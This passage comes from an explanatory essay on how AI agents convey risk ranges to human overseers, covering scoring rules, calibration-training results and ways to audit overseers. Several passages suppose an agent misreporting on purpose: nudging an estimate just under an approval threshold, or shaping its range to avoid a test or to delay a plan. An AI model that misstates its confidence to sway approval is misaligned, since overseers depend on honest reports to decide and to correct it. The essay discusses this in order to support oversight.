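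An agent could likewise report only whether plan B's best estimate is below 10%, the level at which the move stops being worthwhile. Taken literally, "below 10%" is also a range, but in its worst case the plan just breaks even. Even a maxmin overseer who trusted the estimate would then have no reason to refuse. This is an inference from the theory, because the loan experiment tested single scores, not ranges.

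This kind of report hides the ambiguity without removing it. That could be harmful if the same unknown rate applies to a thousand jobs, since the company may need to know that the rate could be 14%. The AI in the loan experiment had all the useful information that the specialists had, but an overseer may know something the agent doesn't. If the overseer knows that last night's backup failed, they need to know whether the agent's estimate was 1% or 9%. The agent can also gain a lot from a small lie near the threshold, because changing 10.5% to 9.5% turns a refusal into an approval.

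People may also learn less from simplified reports. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), each participant saw an AI's original confidence figures, recalibrated figures or broad categories. Between the first and third phases, the average calibration error in participants' own judgements fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among those who saw the original figures. It stayed at 0.067 among those who saw categories and did not improve among those who saw recalibrated figures.

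### Rewarding honest probabilities

Better displays help little if training has led the agent to misstate its confidence. Developers can address this with a *scoring rule*, which assigns a penalty or reward based on the stated probability and the outcome. A rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the probability it believes.

The best-known example is the *Brier score*. An agent that reports a chance *q* of data loss receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the data are lost and *q*² if they survive. The last column of the table gives the average penalty for an agent that believes the chance is 8%.

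| Reported chance | Penalty if data are lost | Penalty if data survive | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0772 |
| 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 | 0.0736 |
| 14% | 0.7396 | 0.0196 | 0.0772 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

An agent that believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* expects an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². It can't change the first term, and it makes the second zero by reporting *q* = *p*. But a small lie, such as reporting 6% instead of 8%, adds only 0.0004 to the average penalty, so even a slight reward for winning approval could outweigh it.

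*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a language model that gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The model earned one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence in both cases. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the average reward is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance therefore earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

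Not every proper score has this property. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence would score zero. The model would therefore do better to give the useless answer unless its best answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

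Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
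| Accuracy on other questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly removed the miscalibration on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The method also needs an answer key, which is hard to provide for an unusual plan. The Brier score also scores an 8% estimate the same whether it comes from a thousand trials or a guess, so it does not reward the agent for revealing that a risk is ambiguous.

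### When confidence only measures consistency

One right or wrong answer is a rough guide to how much a model knows. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models consistent, describes scoring a model's stated chance of success against its accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on a similar target. Each model predicted its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering. Before training, when the models stated their confidence in words, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04. After training, when the researchers read the models' confidence from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.73.

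But the models had partly learned to predict how consistently they would choose the same option, whether or not it was right. Their confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training material and consistency on less familiar ones. For one model tested on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. That model was far too confident on many questions to which it reliably gave the same wrong answer.

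These were small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested several models on several benchmarks and also found that consistency was a weak guide to correctness. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.6. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was the most consistent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but its consistency correlated least with correctness there, at 0.20.

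An agent that built its risk range from the spread of its own repeated estimates would have the same weakness. If it made the same mistake in every estimate, it would report a narrow range for a plan, and an ambiguity-averse overseer would prefer that plan.

### Why ranges are hard to score

Developers might hope to solve this by rewarding honest ranges as well as honest numbers. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can be real-valued, continuous and strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, slightly generalised the theorem. They used it to argue that James Joyce's case for imprecise beliefs conflicts with his view that beliefs are rational when they are accurate. Spelled out, a rule cannot meet all of these conditions if it allows ranges:

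1. The score is a single real number.
2. It depends only on the reported range and on what happens.
3. A small change in the range changes the score only slightly.
4. No report scores worse than some other report whatever happens.
5. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the honest report is strictly better than any other.

For a single event, such as losing the data, each report has a pair of penalties, one if the data are lost and one if they survive. If no report is worse than another in both cases, a report with a higher first penalty must have a lower second one, so all the pairs lie along a line or curve. But a range has two ends that can vary separately, so a continuous rule can't fit every range onto that curve without giving two different ranges the same pair of penalties. The agent then has no reason to choose the honest range over the other.

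Scoring ranges can encourage false precision. Suppose a developer takes the natural approach of averaging the Brier penalties of a range's two ends. From the earlier table, "2% to 14%" receives a penalty of 0.8500 if the data are lost and 0.0100 if they survive. A report of exactly 8% receives 0.8464 and 0.0064, which is 0.0036 lower in each case. An agent therefore reduces its penalty by reporting 8%, even if its evidence supports only the range. The 0.0036 difference is the square of half the range's width, so the developer has unintentionally penalized width.

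Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoided the theorem by dropping its second condition. The decision-maker tells the forecaster how it will use the range and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting payoff. If the forecaster knows the exact method, it can manipulate the result. A company that always used the top of the range would give the agent no reason to report the bottom honestly. So the company draws the weights on the two ends at random after the agent reports. The agent then has to get both ends right, because either could affect its payoff.

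No one has tried this remedy with AI agents, and Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. Simply choosing whether to approve or refuse would also reveal little about the range. For example, if approval is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 10%, reports of "2% to 6%" and "3% to 5%" both lead to approval, whatever weights the company draws.

### Ranges that outcomes can check

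A range is easier to score when it is about a quantity that people will later observe, such as how many minutes a migration takes. The agent can give an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the result falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. The ends of the range are *quantiles* of the agent's forecast. For an 80% range, the *interval score*, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it.

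Suppose the agent thinks the migration is equally likely to take any time up to 100 minutes.

| Reported 80% range | Width | Average penalty for misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 minutes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 to 90 minutes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 to 75 minutes | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The honest range has the lowest total. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent has one forecast for the number of minutes and reports two points from it.

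The weights have to be right, though. If the developer tripled the penalty for width because overseers like narrow ranges, the agent would score best by reporting 30 to 70 minutes as its 80% range, even though it expects that range to contain the result only 40% of the time. Raters who dislike wide ranges could unintentionally add a similar penalty.

The interval score cannot check "between 2% and 14%" for a single plan, because people observe only whether the data survive. But if the company will run the plan a hundred times, the agent can forecast the number of losses. An agent working from a known rate of 8% would give an 80% range of about 5 to 12 losses. An agent that gave equal probability to rates of 2% and 14% would give a range of about 1 to 17. The wider range would show that the rate is ambiguous, and the score would reward the agent for reporting it.

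### Deciding on a rule before reading the report

A company could also change how its overseers decide. Nobody seems to have tested any of the following procedures as a remedy for ambiguity aversion towards AI, although there is evidence about some of their parts.

Overseers could write down the approval rule before they see the agent's report. In theory, planning ahead protects a receiver from messages that make a known risk look vague. For plan B, the rule might be to approve if the best estimate is below 10%. The rule would have to come from the company, and in the survey of prescribers, few wanted the AI company to set the threshold for escalation.

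A written rule can also build in ambiguity aversion. The rule "Refuse if the top of the range is above 10%" would reject plan B, even though it is worth $2,000 on average. If the company wants extra caution about irreversible harm, it could lower the threshold for every plan, whether the estimate is precise or vague. An agent that learned the rule might still report estimates just below the threshold.

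It is less clear whether the overseer should see the options separately or together. Showing them together could increase ambiguity aversion through comparative ignorance, but an overseer who sees only one might miss a safer plan. A compromise would be to show plan B first and ask what known risk the overseer would find equally bad. If they answered 9% and then refused plan B after seeing plan A's known 10% risk, the contradiction would be visible. The agent could still influence the comparison by choosing which alternatives to present, so the company should require the same kind of estimate for every option, including doing nothing.

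### Paying for evidence that could change the choice

An ambiguity-averse overseer may ask for more tests whenever a range is wide, but a test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Suppose again that moving the records saves $10,000 and losing them costs $100,000, and that the overseer thinks the two ends of each range are equally likely.

| Range | Average value of approving now | Most that a perfect test is worth |
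|---|---|---|
| 2% to 9% | $4,500 | $0 |
| 9% to 11% | $0 | $500 |
| 2% to 14% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The overseer should approve at either end of the first range, so testing it is pointless even though it is more than three times as wide as the second. For the third range, a perfect test would avoid a $4,000 average loss half the time. An overseer could do this calculation before asking for a test, and should also decide what each result would mean.

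An agent could report a range that crosses the threshold in order to delay a plan, or keep its range just below the threshold to avoid a test. The calculation therefore depends on honest ranges, and a company can judge whether they are honest only from a long record.

### Checking ranges and overseers against outcomes

If an agent gives 50 separate 80% ranges for observable quantities, about 40 should contain the result. If only 30 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. But an agent could pass this check by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time. The interval score would expose this because it penalizes width.

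The company can check its overseers in a similar way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the cases where the AI is most likely to do better. The comparison distinguishes people who follow the AI too often or too rarely from people who follow it in the wrong cases. The same comparison could show whether an overseer should approve more plans or different ones.

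Refused plans are harder to check because they were never carried out. A company could run a random sample of them on copies of the database, together with approved plans that had the same best estimates but narrower ranges. If the refused plans lost data no more often than the approved ones, the overseers had avoided them without good reason. If the refused plans lost data more often, the agent's estimates were too low when its ranges were wide, and the overseers were right to be wary.
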